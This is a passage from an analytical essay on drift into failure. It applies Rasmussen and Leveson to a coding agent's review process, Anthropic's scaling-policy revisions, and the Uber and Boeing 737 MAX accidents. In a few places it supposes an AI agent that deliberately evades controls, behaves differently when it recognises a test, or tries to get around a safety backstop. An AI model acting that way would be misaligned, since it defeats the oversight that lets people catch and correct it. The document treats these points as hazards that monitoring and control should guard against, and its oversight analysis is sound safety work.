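The safety researcher Sidney Dekker calls this kind of gradual movement *drift into failure*. Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* traces the idea to Rasmussen's model. People usually judge each step against the one before it. If an airline lengthens the interval between inspections by 10 per cent at a time, every extension looks minor, but ten of them make the interval about 2.6 times as long (1.1¹⁰). An inspector who compares the latest interval only with last year's may miss the total increase, which a comparison with the original interval would show.

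A good safety record can also weaken the safety work that produced it. In *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, Marais and Leveson describe a feedback loop that begins when a programme succeeds in reducing incidents. People then become less alert to danger, and managers move money from safety to performance. The system runs closer to its limits, and the new risks may show up as one large accident instead of many small incidents.

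Marais and Leveson suggest that a very safe system may have to tolerate some minor incidents to keep people alert, though drills might do the same with less harm. They also give a reason to distrust falling incident counts. When the Federal Aviation Administration gave pilots immunity for reporting near-collisions, the number of reports tripled. When it withdrew the immunity, reports fell to a sixth, presumably because pilots were less willing to report near-collisions rather than because fewer occurred.

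### Ordinary work around a coding agent

Carlucci and colleagues looked for similar processes in their generic AI company, whose engineers use a coding agent on the company's own software. They used Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), in which the analyst lists the activities that make up a job and traces how the output of each one feeds, limits or times the others. The analyst then asks what could happen if several activities varied at once, each within its acceptable range.

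One of the four patterns they derived is *correlated control drift*, in which exceptions to the agent's permissions accumulate, staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and review requirements stay the same while the volume of code grows. Each change is reasonable, but the same wish for speed and the same growing trust drive them all, so the controls weaken together, and a fault that gets past one is likely to get past the rest.

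A *model swap discontinuity* occurs when a company installs a new model while its monitors are still calibrated to the old one's behaviour. In Rasmussen's terms, the swap suddenly moves the boundary of safe performance without any change in where the work is.

*Codebase saturation* happens over months. The agent reads the company's existing code before it writes more, and a growing share of that code, including the tests and documentation, is its own earlier work. Any systematic bias in the agent then becomes part of the standard used to recognise mistakes in review and testing.

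In *rationale-anchored review*, the reviewer receives the agent's explanation along with its code and checks whether the code does what the explanation describes. Even a careful reviewer with plenty of time can be misled by the explanation. Showing the reviewer the code before the explanation might help.

Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, which describe how companies intend the work to be done, whereas FRAM is meant for observing how people do it. The patterns are therefore plausible mechanisms that nobody has yet shown to occur at any developer. The method also assumes that nobody is working against the controls, so it would miss an agent that deliberately evaded them. To detect drift, Carlucci and colleagues suggest that companies track measures such as the number and age of permission exceptions and the volume of agent-written changes relative to reviewers' capacity.

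### Forty hours of review

A hypothetical company requires a person to approve every change its coding agent makes, and its reviewers have 40 hours a week to do this. At 100 changes a week, they can spend an average of 24 minutes on each. A year later the agent produces 400 changes a week. Spending 24 minutes on each would take 160 hours, so the reviewers now average 6 minutes. They still approve every change, so nobody has broken the rule, and an auditor who looks for missing approvals will find none.

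Suppose that 5 per cent of the changes contain a serious fault, and that reviewers find 80 per cent of these faults when they have 24 minutes but only 30 per cent when they have 6.

| Per week | 100 changes | 400 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes for each change | 24 | 6 |
| Serious faults | 5 | 20 |
| Faults the reviewers find | 4 | 6 |
| Faults they miss | 1 | 14 |

The company knows how many faults its reviewers find, but not how many they miss. The number found has risen from 4 to 6, so review seems to be working. But it has fallen from 4 per cent to 1.5 per cent of all changes, which a manager could take as a sign that the agent now writes better code and needs less review. That conclusion would start the loop that Marais and Leveson describe.

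The agent may have improved, but the share of faulty changes would have to fall from 5 per cent to less than 0.4 per cent for the reviewers to miss only one fault a week at the new pace. An alignment assessment of the model would not detect the problem, because the model may behave the same at 400 changes a week as it did at 100.

The company could make the boundary visible by planting known faults in some of the changes, counting how many the reviewers find, and removing any they miss before release. If a proper review turned out to take 15 minutes, the company would know that 40 hours is enough for 160 changes. Any further changes would have to wait, or the company would have to hire more reviewers. Uber reduced human attention more openly when it cut the number of operators in each automated test car from two to one.

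### Revisions to a developer's own limits

AI developers also set limits for themselves and revise them while competing with one another. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment, reports that the company committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risks acceptable.

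The table lists four changes that loosened or narrowed a requirement, with the company's reasons.

| Version | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Longer interval between full evaluations, from three months to six | The shorter interval favoured frequent tests over better ones |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No more commitment to define the next level's evaluations in advance | Capability thresholds do not fall into neat levels |
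| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Theft by the few capable employees would add little to the risks in question |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Separation of the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry | If one developer paused alone, the least careful ones could set the pace |

Other changes went the opposite way. Version 2.1 added a capability threshold for weapons development, and version 3.0 introduced regular risk reports, with outside review in some circumstances. In its revision log, Anthropic (2026) also admits to lapses. Before version 2.0, it finished one set of evaluations three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk from these lapses minimal and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and better compliance tracking.

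Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) made the largest change. In it, Anthropic sets out recommendations for the whole industry but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development where necessary if it has clear evidence of a significant lead, or if its competitors can all make strong safety arguments that it can't yet match. The goals in its new safety roadmap are public, but it does not treat them as hard commitments.

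Anthropic (2026) presents the revision as a result of experience. The company had expected its capability thresholds to give clear answers, but they did not. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high either. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies ended. The old policy did succeed in leading the company to develop better filters for dangerous content.

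Anthropic adds that it could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safety levels so loosely that they were easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose. This counts in its favour, because an organisation can drift without changing any of its rules, as the reviewers did, whereas a published revision gives outsiders something to examine. Keeping a commitment that rests on a poor forecast can also tie up staff who would reduce more risk elsewhere. But Anthropic's reasons also include an anti-regulatory political climate and requirements that one company would find very hard to meet alone, and these pressures do not reduce the hazards.

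### The resignations of September and October 2026

Jacob Coxon was one of two people who left AI companies in the autumn of 2026 and described the same pressures from inside. He had worked as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and resigned in September. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. Researchers could see the hazards and carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

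Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in a personal post that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger thought the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Coxon's account of the competition is close to Anthropic's reasoning for version 3.0, but Coxon and Anthropic disagree about whether the competition justifies carrying on.

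David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in October and published an essay in *The Atlantic*. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) reports that he blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule, and said that its sprint from launch to launch left too little room for care. *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI's trial-and-error approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that their scale grows with the systems' abilities. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

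Trial and error finds the boundary by crossing it. That can be a sensible way to learn when a crossing does little harm and can be reversed, as when OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o within days. It is a bad way to learn about irreversible losses, so the dispute depends partly on which kind of failure comes next. Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reports that Robinson wanted AI companies to adopt layers of safeguards like those in aviation and nuclear power. Rasmussen's warning applies to these safeguards too, because a layer's decay will go unnoticed unless someone tests that layer separately.

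Two resignations are limited evidence, because employees who are satisfied with their company's caution seldom publish essays about it. The resignations also don't show how close any system is to causing a loss. They are better evidence that the pressure exists, especially since Anthropic cites competition as a reason for changing its policy.

### Telling drift from justified adaptation

Organisations sometimes have good reason to relax a limit, so a relaxed limit does not prove drift. A useful test is whether people relaxed it because of new evidence about the hazards or only because of pressure. If the company with the coding agent gave its reviewers a better tool, and they then found as many planted faults in 6 minutes as they used to find in 24, the shorter review would be a justified adaptation. Without that measurement, the only reason for the shorter review would be the backlog of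 changes.

NASA's engineers would have said they had new evidence, since the shuttle kept coming back. The test should therefore also require that the evidence could have shown the opposite. A safe flight with a damaged seal could hardly have shown that the seals were dangerous, so it was poor evidence that they were safe. Before relaxing a limit, people should write down what result would make them keep or tighten it.

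Anthropic's revisions give mixed results on this test. The company justified the longer evaluation interval with evidence about the quality of the tests, not with evidence that dangerous abilities take longer than three months to appear. It justified the exclusion of insiders with an argument about who could cause the harm in question, and cited no new finding. It made that change in the same month it first put the standard into effect, which is a reason for closer scrutiny but does not prove the argument wrong.

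For version 3.0, ambiguous test results are a reason for caution, and Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards when it was unsure. The claim that one developer pausing alone could make the world less safe is about hazards, because the total risk depends on what every developer does. But the company wrote that this situation had not yet arisen, so it relaxed its commitment based on a forecast. Outsiders could later check part of that forecast, for example by seeing whether other developers weaken their safeguards when a cautious competitor slows down.

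Anthropic has adopted a similar test for its roadmap. It says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because the company failed to reach it, and it keeps old roadmaps online. Anyone checking for drift should compare each new roadmap with both the first one and the previous one, for the same reason that an airline's inspector should look up the original maintenance interval.

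## The 2018 Uber automated-vehicle death in Tempe

Until the autumn of 2017, each of Uber's automated test cars carried two people, one in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency and one beside them to record the car's behaviour on a laptop. Uber then fitted a tablet that made recording easier and removed the second person, which let it run more cars. The tablet was a reason to think one person could do both jobs, but not that someone sitting alone would keep watching the road. About five months later, on the night of 18 March 2018, one of the cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona.

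### The last six seconds

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car, a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own driving system, was travelling at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit.

The software classified each object the sensors detected as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or other. It then predicted the object's path from the usual goal of that class and the object's earlier positions. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. The software assigned no goal to an object classed as "other", so it treated the object as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and started again.

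| Seconds before impact | Class given to Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
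| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; too late to steer around, and the software suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It also kept discarding her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was crossing the road.

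Uber's engineers deliberately included the one-second suppression because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. If avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the software waited a second to check the hazard or let the operator take over, without warning the operator that it was waiting. After that second, it braked hard only if braking within its limits would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even though harder braking would have softened the impact.

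The operator had looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after. She told investigators that she had been paying attention to the tablet, but it had recorded no interaction. Her own phone was streaming a television show, and she had looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving.

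### The controls around the car

Uber's software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's speed, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Yet Uber trained its operators with motorised dummies that stepped into the road, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. The people who trained the operators thus knew of a hazard that the software's design did not provide for, as some engineers had known of the Mars lander's false signals.

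The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians but switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the car's brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. The crews over Überlingen had faced a similar conflict, with two controllers and no agreed priority. Uber avoided the conflict by removing one controller. After the crash, its engineers changed the frequency of their radars and worked with Volvo on a priority rule so that both systems could stay on.

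That left the operator. A camera filmed her face, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, and dismissed nine of them. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. She had driven the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

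Uber's automated-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also managed safety, despite having no experience in safety management.

Arizona required little of companies testing automated vehicles. A company testing a car with nobody inside had to send the state a written statement that the car met a few basic requirements, but companies that kept an operator in the car did not have to submit anything. The federal regulator invited developers to submit safety assessments but did not require or evaluate them.

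These arrangements all relied on one person, the operator. The software suppressed its braking partly to let her act, and the state asked for no statement because an operator was present. In Leveson's terms, her process model was probably that the car could handle the driving, which 73 uneventful trips would have encouraged. Her supervisors believed she was watching the road and had a feedback channel that could have corrected that belief, but they did not use it.

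### Probable cause and prosecution

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

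An analysis by Visual Expert, a human factors website, calls this conclusion "highly surprising". The NTSB had accepted that people are very poor at monitoring automation that seldom fails. If so, an operator's inattention is a predictable result of having a person monitor such automation, and it is odd to rank the inattention above that arrangement as a cause. The NTSB's conclusion has some support, since the operator chose to stream a show and Uber had forbidden it. But 18 violations in a small number of checks suggest that the problem was not limited to one operator.

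The NTSB's recommendations also fit poorly with the ranking. Of the six, two went to the federal regulator, two to Arizona, one to an association of state motor vehicle officials and one to Uber. None concerned how an individual operator should behave. The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, objected to calling the event an accident because he considered everything about it predictable except the time and place. His view counts against treating it as one of Perrow's normal accidents.

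The NTSB does not assign legal blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. *What's my role?* (Ryan, 2024) reports that prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and that the company settled with Herzberg's family out of court. In 2020, however, a grand jury charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

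In *Death By Uber 1*, Green contrasts the charge against Vasquez with Uber's escape from liability. Gupta (2021) argues in *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* that several parties should share liability for such a death. Some writers would call Vasquez's position a moral crumple zone, since she took the blame for a system she had limited control over.

### What the systems analyses add

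In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues applied eight methods to the crash, including CAST, the investigation method built on STAMP. They favoured AcciMap, which is based on Rasmussen's work and charts decisions at every level from equipment to government, with arrows between those that influenced each other. CAST was the only other method that covered every level, but they considered it slower and harder to apply, and noted that it assumes a hierarchy that may not exist between organisations. However, AcciMap does not show a gradual move toward unsafe operation, such as the steps that left one operator alone in the car.

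The AcciMap identifies 19 actors and 39 decisions, actions and events. Its most useful addition to the NTSB's account is why Uber was testing in Arizona. California's regulators had insisted on a permit, Uber had refused to get one, and the state had revoked the registrations of Uber's cars. Arizona's governor then encouraged the company to test there. A control structure drawn only for Arizona would show a regulator with weak rules, but not that a company could choose its regulator, which gives states a reason to keep their rules weak.

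Stanton and colleagues also examine the crash site and the operators' working conditions. Herzberg was taking a direct route to a homeless shelter, across a median strip with brickwork that resembled a crossing. Operators worked eight-hour shifts alone, and their duties included looking at a tablet. The 21 recommendations therefore include fencing off such medians and having two drivers swap tasks regularly.

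The analysis predates the final NTSB report, and the two differ on some facts. Stanton and colleagues report that the road had no lighting, and recommend improving it. The NTSB found that five of the six nearby street lights were working when police arrived, and that the lighting was good enough for an attentive operator to see the pedestrian. The two accounts also differ on why Volvo's automatic braking was off. Stanton and colleagues say it was because false detections could cause an erratic ride, which is closer to the NTSB's explanation of the one-second suppression.

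*Actor Map and AcciMap*, a separate paper by Stanton and Salmon, describes the wider influences as "necessary for the collision to occur". That is too strong for some of them. The lack of national standards allowed Uber to use a single operator but did not force it to, and Fortune (2019) reports that other developers, such as Cruise, used two. An arrow on an AcciMap represents the analysts' judgement that one thing influenced another, but showing that removing the first would have prevented the second requires other evidence.

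### Would a better classifier have been enough?

Herzberg might well have survived if the classifier had recognised her as a pedestrian early and kept that classification, because the software could then have used her speed to predict that she would cross. Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which recognised her 4.5 seconds before the original impact, began braking more than 4 seconds before it, and avoided the collision. But Uber had also changed how the software predicted paths, stored earlier positions and braked, so the simulation does not show what a better classifier would have done by itself.

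Besides a better classifier, another possible remedy was for the software to keep Herzberg's earlier positions. These would have shown her crossing the road however the software classified her, and the same unreliable classifier might have done no harm.

Better evidence supports leaving Volvo's braking on, which would have required no change to Uber's classifier. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, the braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These were the manufacturer's own simulations and assumed ideal sensors. However, the British organisation Thatcham Research recreated the crash on a test track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and found that a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

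Removing the one-second suppression alone would have achieved little. When the suppression began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg, too close for the software to stop it within its braking limits, so the other rule would still have prevented hard braking. If Uber had dropped both rules, a rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car would have hit her at 30 to 35 mph, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. With the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash, the estimated impact speed falls to the low twenties, which a pedestrian is much more likely to survive.

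The organisational changes, such as a safety department, are harder to test because nobody can simulate their effects. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Of the changes, the camera system that Uber installed later is the most likely to have kept the operator attentive. It sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. Seven of the operator's 23 downward glances in the last three minutes lasted at least three seconds, so a chime would probably have sounded before the final glance.

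A second person might have discouraged the operator from watching a show, but that person's job was to make notes on a laptop, so they might not have seen Herzberg either. A safety plan or a state permit could have helped only by leading to one of the other changes. Pennsylvania's later experience suggests that permits can do this. Six companies applied, and the state asked each of them for more information before approving it. For tests above 25 mph, the state required either a second operator or enhanced training.

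Any one of several changes to the software or to the arrangements around it might therefore have prevented the death, so the case does not show that work on the component was futile. But Uber was testing on public roads partly to find its software's errors, so it could not rely on having already removed them. The tests needed another safeguard, such as Volvo's brakes or an attentive operator. The same was true of the hacking tests in which Claude models reached real systems.

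### A learned component without aims

According to Ryan, Uber's system used machine learning both to classify objects and to predict their paths. The crash was a less pure case of component interaction than the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, because one part did perform badly. Its errors were so harmful because a design rule erased an object's history whenever its class changed. By testing the classifier on separate images, engineers could have counted its mistakes, but they would not have learned that switching between two wrong answers could hide a person's movement. Kroll and colleagues note more generally that engineers' tests depend on anticipating the conditions of use.

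The case is a less useful guide to models that pursue aims. Uber's engineers could learn from simulating the crash because their software, unlike a model that recognised a test, had no reason to behave differently in a simulation. Volvo's brakes could serve as a backstop because Uber's software would not try to get around them, whereas an AI agent might.

A model with good aims and broader understanding might also have done better than Uber's software. It could have slowed down for an object it could not identify, or warned a supervisor that the operator was not watching the road. But good aims would not have been enough, as with the purchasing agents who shared a budget. The model would also have needed access to the camera that filmed the operator and permission to brake hard when it was unsure.

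## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the certification of automated decisions

Unlike Uber's experimental car, which was tested in a state that asked for almost no evidence of its safety, Boeing's 737 MAX airliner went through nearly five years of review before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified it in March 2017. At the 2022 aviation accident rate, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before being in a fatal accident, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). Yet two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing all 346 people aboard. On both flights, an automated function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor.

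### What MCAS did

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737 and might not have met the FAA's handling requirements in fast, tightening turns, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the flight control computer. MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down and change how heavy the control column felt to the pilot.

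MCAS responded to the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A wing stalls, or loses much of its lift, if this angle gets too large. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on any given flight. If that sensor read too high, MCAS would push down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally. The pilots could trim the nose back up, but MCAS could act again because the sensor would still read too high.

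On 29 October 2018, a false sensor reading activated MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 after it took off from Jakarta. The false reading also made the control column shake, as it does to warn of a stall, and made the instruments show wrong speeds and altitudes. MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea with 189 people aboard. MCAS had also activated on the aircraft's previous flight, but that crew landed safely.

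Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, with 157 people aboard. The Ethiopian news agency ENA (2022) reports that the plane's left sensor failed just after takeoff and MCAS activated four times.

Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the first crash (Molloy, *Lion Air Flight 610*, 2019). Ethiopian investigators named the repeated MCAS commands as the probable cause of the second (quoted in AeroInside, *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*). The American NTSB (2022) objected that the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to human performance, and published its comments itself after the Ethiopians left them out of the report. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* describes similar French criticism, but also says people had long accepted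 that design and certification mistakes created the conditions for the crash.

### Which specification the software met

MCAS carried out its programmed instructions correctly, given the reading it received, and in that sense it met its specification. But Boeing also required that MCAS not interfere with recovery from a dive or have any objectionable interaction with the pilots' flying. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) concludes that MCAS violated both requirements in both crashes. As with the Mars lander's software, whether MCAS met its requirements depends on which level of requirements one checks.

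Unlike the loss of the lander, these crashes began with a faulty sensor reading, and engineers had good reason to expect one. The committee cites CNN's count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of such sensors failing or needing to be repaired, replaced or adjusted. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Six months later another engineer asked what would happen if the reading was wrong, and a colleague answered that MCAS would shut down immediately. MCAS had no such protection, so the colleague's process model of the software was incorrect.

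### When one part gains authority

In its first design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. It activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, as in a tight turn, so a false angle-of-attack reading alone would not have activated it in ordinary flight. Then test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to slower flight, where it no longer required a high g-force, and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original.

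The change also made pilots' reaction times matter more. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so it reached the old limit of 0.6 degrees in a little over two seconds. A pilot who reacted after ten seconds faced the same movement as one who reacted after four. Under the new limit of 2.5 degrees, the stabiliser would have moved about 1.1 degrees after four seconds and reached the limit before ten.

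Boeing did not update its safety assessment to cover the new low-speed function. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that the assessment covered the software requirements only up to revision C. Revision D added the low-speed function, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. Boeing had reasoned that high speed was the critical case. A given movement of the stabiliser does have more effect at high speed, but this reasoning ignores how many more situations the new version could act in.

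A separate analysis of combined failures had the same weakness. It considered the loss of one angle-of-attack sensor together with a false reading from the other, and rated this catastrophic. Because this was already the worst rating, Boeing did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. The analysis therefore never covered a false reading from one sensor alone, which happened on both flights.

FAA rules allowed Boeing to reassess only the parts of the older 737 that it had changed and the areas those changes affected. When the FAA asked whether the many small changes might together require more pilot training, Boeing answered that the guidance did not require it to consider cumulative effects, and the FAA accepted that answer. The international reviewers recommended evaluating every change across the whole aircraft, including its flight and maintenance crews.

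An AI agent gains authority when someone gives it a new tool, widens its permissions or lets it act with fewer confirmations, even if the model stays the same. Developers test new models before release, but in 2026 it is less clear who reassesses an existing model when its powers grow. Carlucci and colleagues found that developers' public documents named nobody who maintains the policy on what a model may access. The EU AI Act will require a new assessment when a company substantially modifies a high-risk system, but those duties do not apply yet. Companies could already write every permission and limit into the safety assessment and treat the assessment as expired when one of them changes.

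### What Boeing expected of pilots

In its safety argument, Boeing relied on pilots to stop an unwanted activation. It assumed they would recognise a runaway stabiliser, a fault they already trained for, and react within about four seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting the FAA's guidance on reaction times.

Boeing had evidence against the assumption that pilots would respond quickly. In simulator sessions in 2012, one test pilot reacted in about four seconds, while another took more than ten and found the result catastrophic. Boeing repeated the finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA. Two pilots are too few to estimate how often crews would be slow, but the second pilot's reaction showed that Boeing could not count on a quick response.

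The tests were also easier than a real emergency. They left out the shaking control column and conflicting instrument displays that a false sensor reading would cause but an ordinary runaway stabiliser would not. In Boeing's engineering simulator, the wheel for moving the stabiliser by hand lacked realistic resistance. Boeing also assumed that MAX pilots would have experience on the previous 737, but the first officer on the Ethiopian flight had gone straight to the MAX.

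Most pilots had never heard of MCAS. Boeing wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training, and in 2013 its employees noted that emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". On 30 March 2016, a few hours after managers approved the more powerful version, Boeing's chief technical pilot emailed the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the manuals. He wrote that it operated only far outside normal flight. The FAA official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew about it.

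An alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80 per cent of the fleet, because the software enabled it only on aircraft with an optional display. The crews had switches that could cut power to the stabiliser's motor, but lacked much of the information they needed to choose that remedy quickly.

The National Academies call the design of human-machine interaction a central challenge and say researchers are still studying how far a system's safety depends on its operator. Regulators have not settled this question for AI either. The EU's coming rules require competent people to oversee high-risk systems but set no standard for how quickly overseers must notice a fault. Developers' safety frameworks rely on people to stop an agent, but Carlucci and colleagues point out that a stop command can come too late even when everyone does their job.

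A company could test this by planting a harmful but reversible action during an ordinary shift, among the usual alerts, without warning the staff who oversee the agent. It should record the slowest responses as well as the typical one, and it should not test the engineers who built the agent.

### Evidence from a military tanker

Boeing had already used a version of MCAS on the KC-46, a refuelling tanker for the US Air Force. Kroll and colleagues report that Boeing presented that version's success to regulators as sufficient evidence for the MAX. But the two versions had little in common beyond their name and general purpose.

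| Feature | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX at the time of the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors that MCAS used | At least two | One |
| Number of movements | One per activation | Repeated |
| Power to lower the nose | Limited, so easier to counteract | Up to 2.5 degrees each time |
| How pilots could stop it | Pull back on the control column | Carry out the procedure for a runaway stabiliser |

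Years of safe tanker flights could show that a limited version of MCAS with two sensors worked well, but they provided almost no evidence about a stronger version that relied on one. The tanker's record also made people less cautious, since Boeing's engineers did not consider MCAS new, partly because it was already flying on the tanker.

Even an identical part would have needed a new assessment. The National Academies note that acceptable risk can differ for the same aircraft in military and commercial use, and that a safety case depends on the system operating in conditions similar to those its designers considered.

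AI developers also use evidence about one product to judge another. Anthropic had a better reason than Boeing to do this when it inferred Claude Fable 5's alignment from its assessment of the model that Fable 5 shares with Claude Mythos 5. The inference is reasonable for the model's dispositions but not for losses, which also depend on each product's safeguards and users. A company that builds an agent on either model should list what its product shares with the tested one and what it has changed, and collect new evidence about the changes.

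### The manufacturer as assessor

American law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to check compliance on its behalf. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated organisation, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, to cover all of Boeing's airliner programmes.

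The FAA at first kept the job of approving the safety analyses related to MCAS, but delegated it to Boeing in the last months before certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that most aviation authorities delegate such work, and that delegation does not compromise safety if the authority stays sufficiently involved. In this case the reviewers found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, and believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

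The engineer who asked about the single sensor in 2015 was a Boeing employee with this authority. At least four such employees also prepared, approved or received the documents about the slow test pilot. Lack of technical knowledge was therefore not the main problem. The people who had that knowledge worked for Boeing, whose costs and schedule were at stake, and the company's procedures called for them to try to resolve problems internally before going to the FAA.

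House Republicans called the committee's report partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the international reviewers had independently reached similar conclusions about delegation a year earlier. The FAA's draft review after the first crash found gaps in the information Boeing had supplied, but no breach of the rules. If no rule was broken, an aircraft could comply with the rules and still be unsafe.

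In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and gives the FAA a say in which of their employees may act on its behalf. It also bars the FAA from delegating findings about critical design features until the agency has validated the underlying assumptions about human behaviour. In 2024 an expert panel created by the act found that Boeing had reduced but not eliminated the opportunities for retaliation against employees who act for the FAA.

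In 2026, AI developers still do much of the assessment of their own models. California's SB 53 and Anthropic's scaling policy allow this, and the EU AI Act will let providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems check their own compliance. An outside assessor would also need access to the design. The FAA staff who were still responsible for parts of the MAX had only a fragmented description of MCAS, and the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case also did not receive an adequate description of the system.

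### Certifying a part that has learned its behaviour

A reviewer with the right documents could have found the 2.5-degree limit and traced it to the hazard it created. Certification normally depends on this kind of tracing, from hazards to requirements to tests. Engineers often set a risk target for each component, so testing components is part of the method.

Machine learning interrupts the tracing because developers define much of a program's behaviour through examples. If they train a program to recognise pedestrians from labelled images, no document states which image features should count, and reading the code will not reveal which pedestrians the program will miss.

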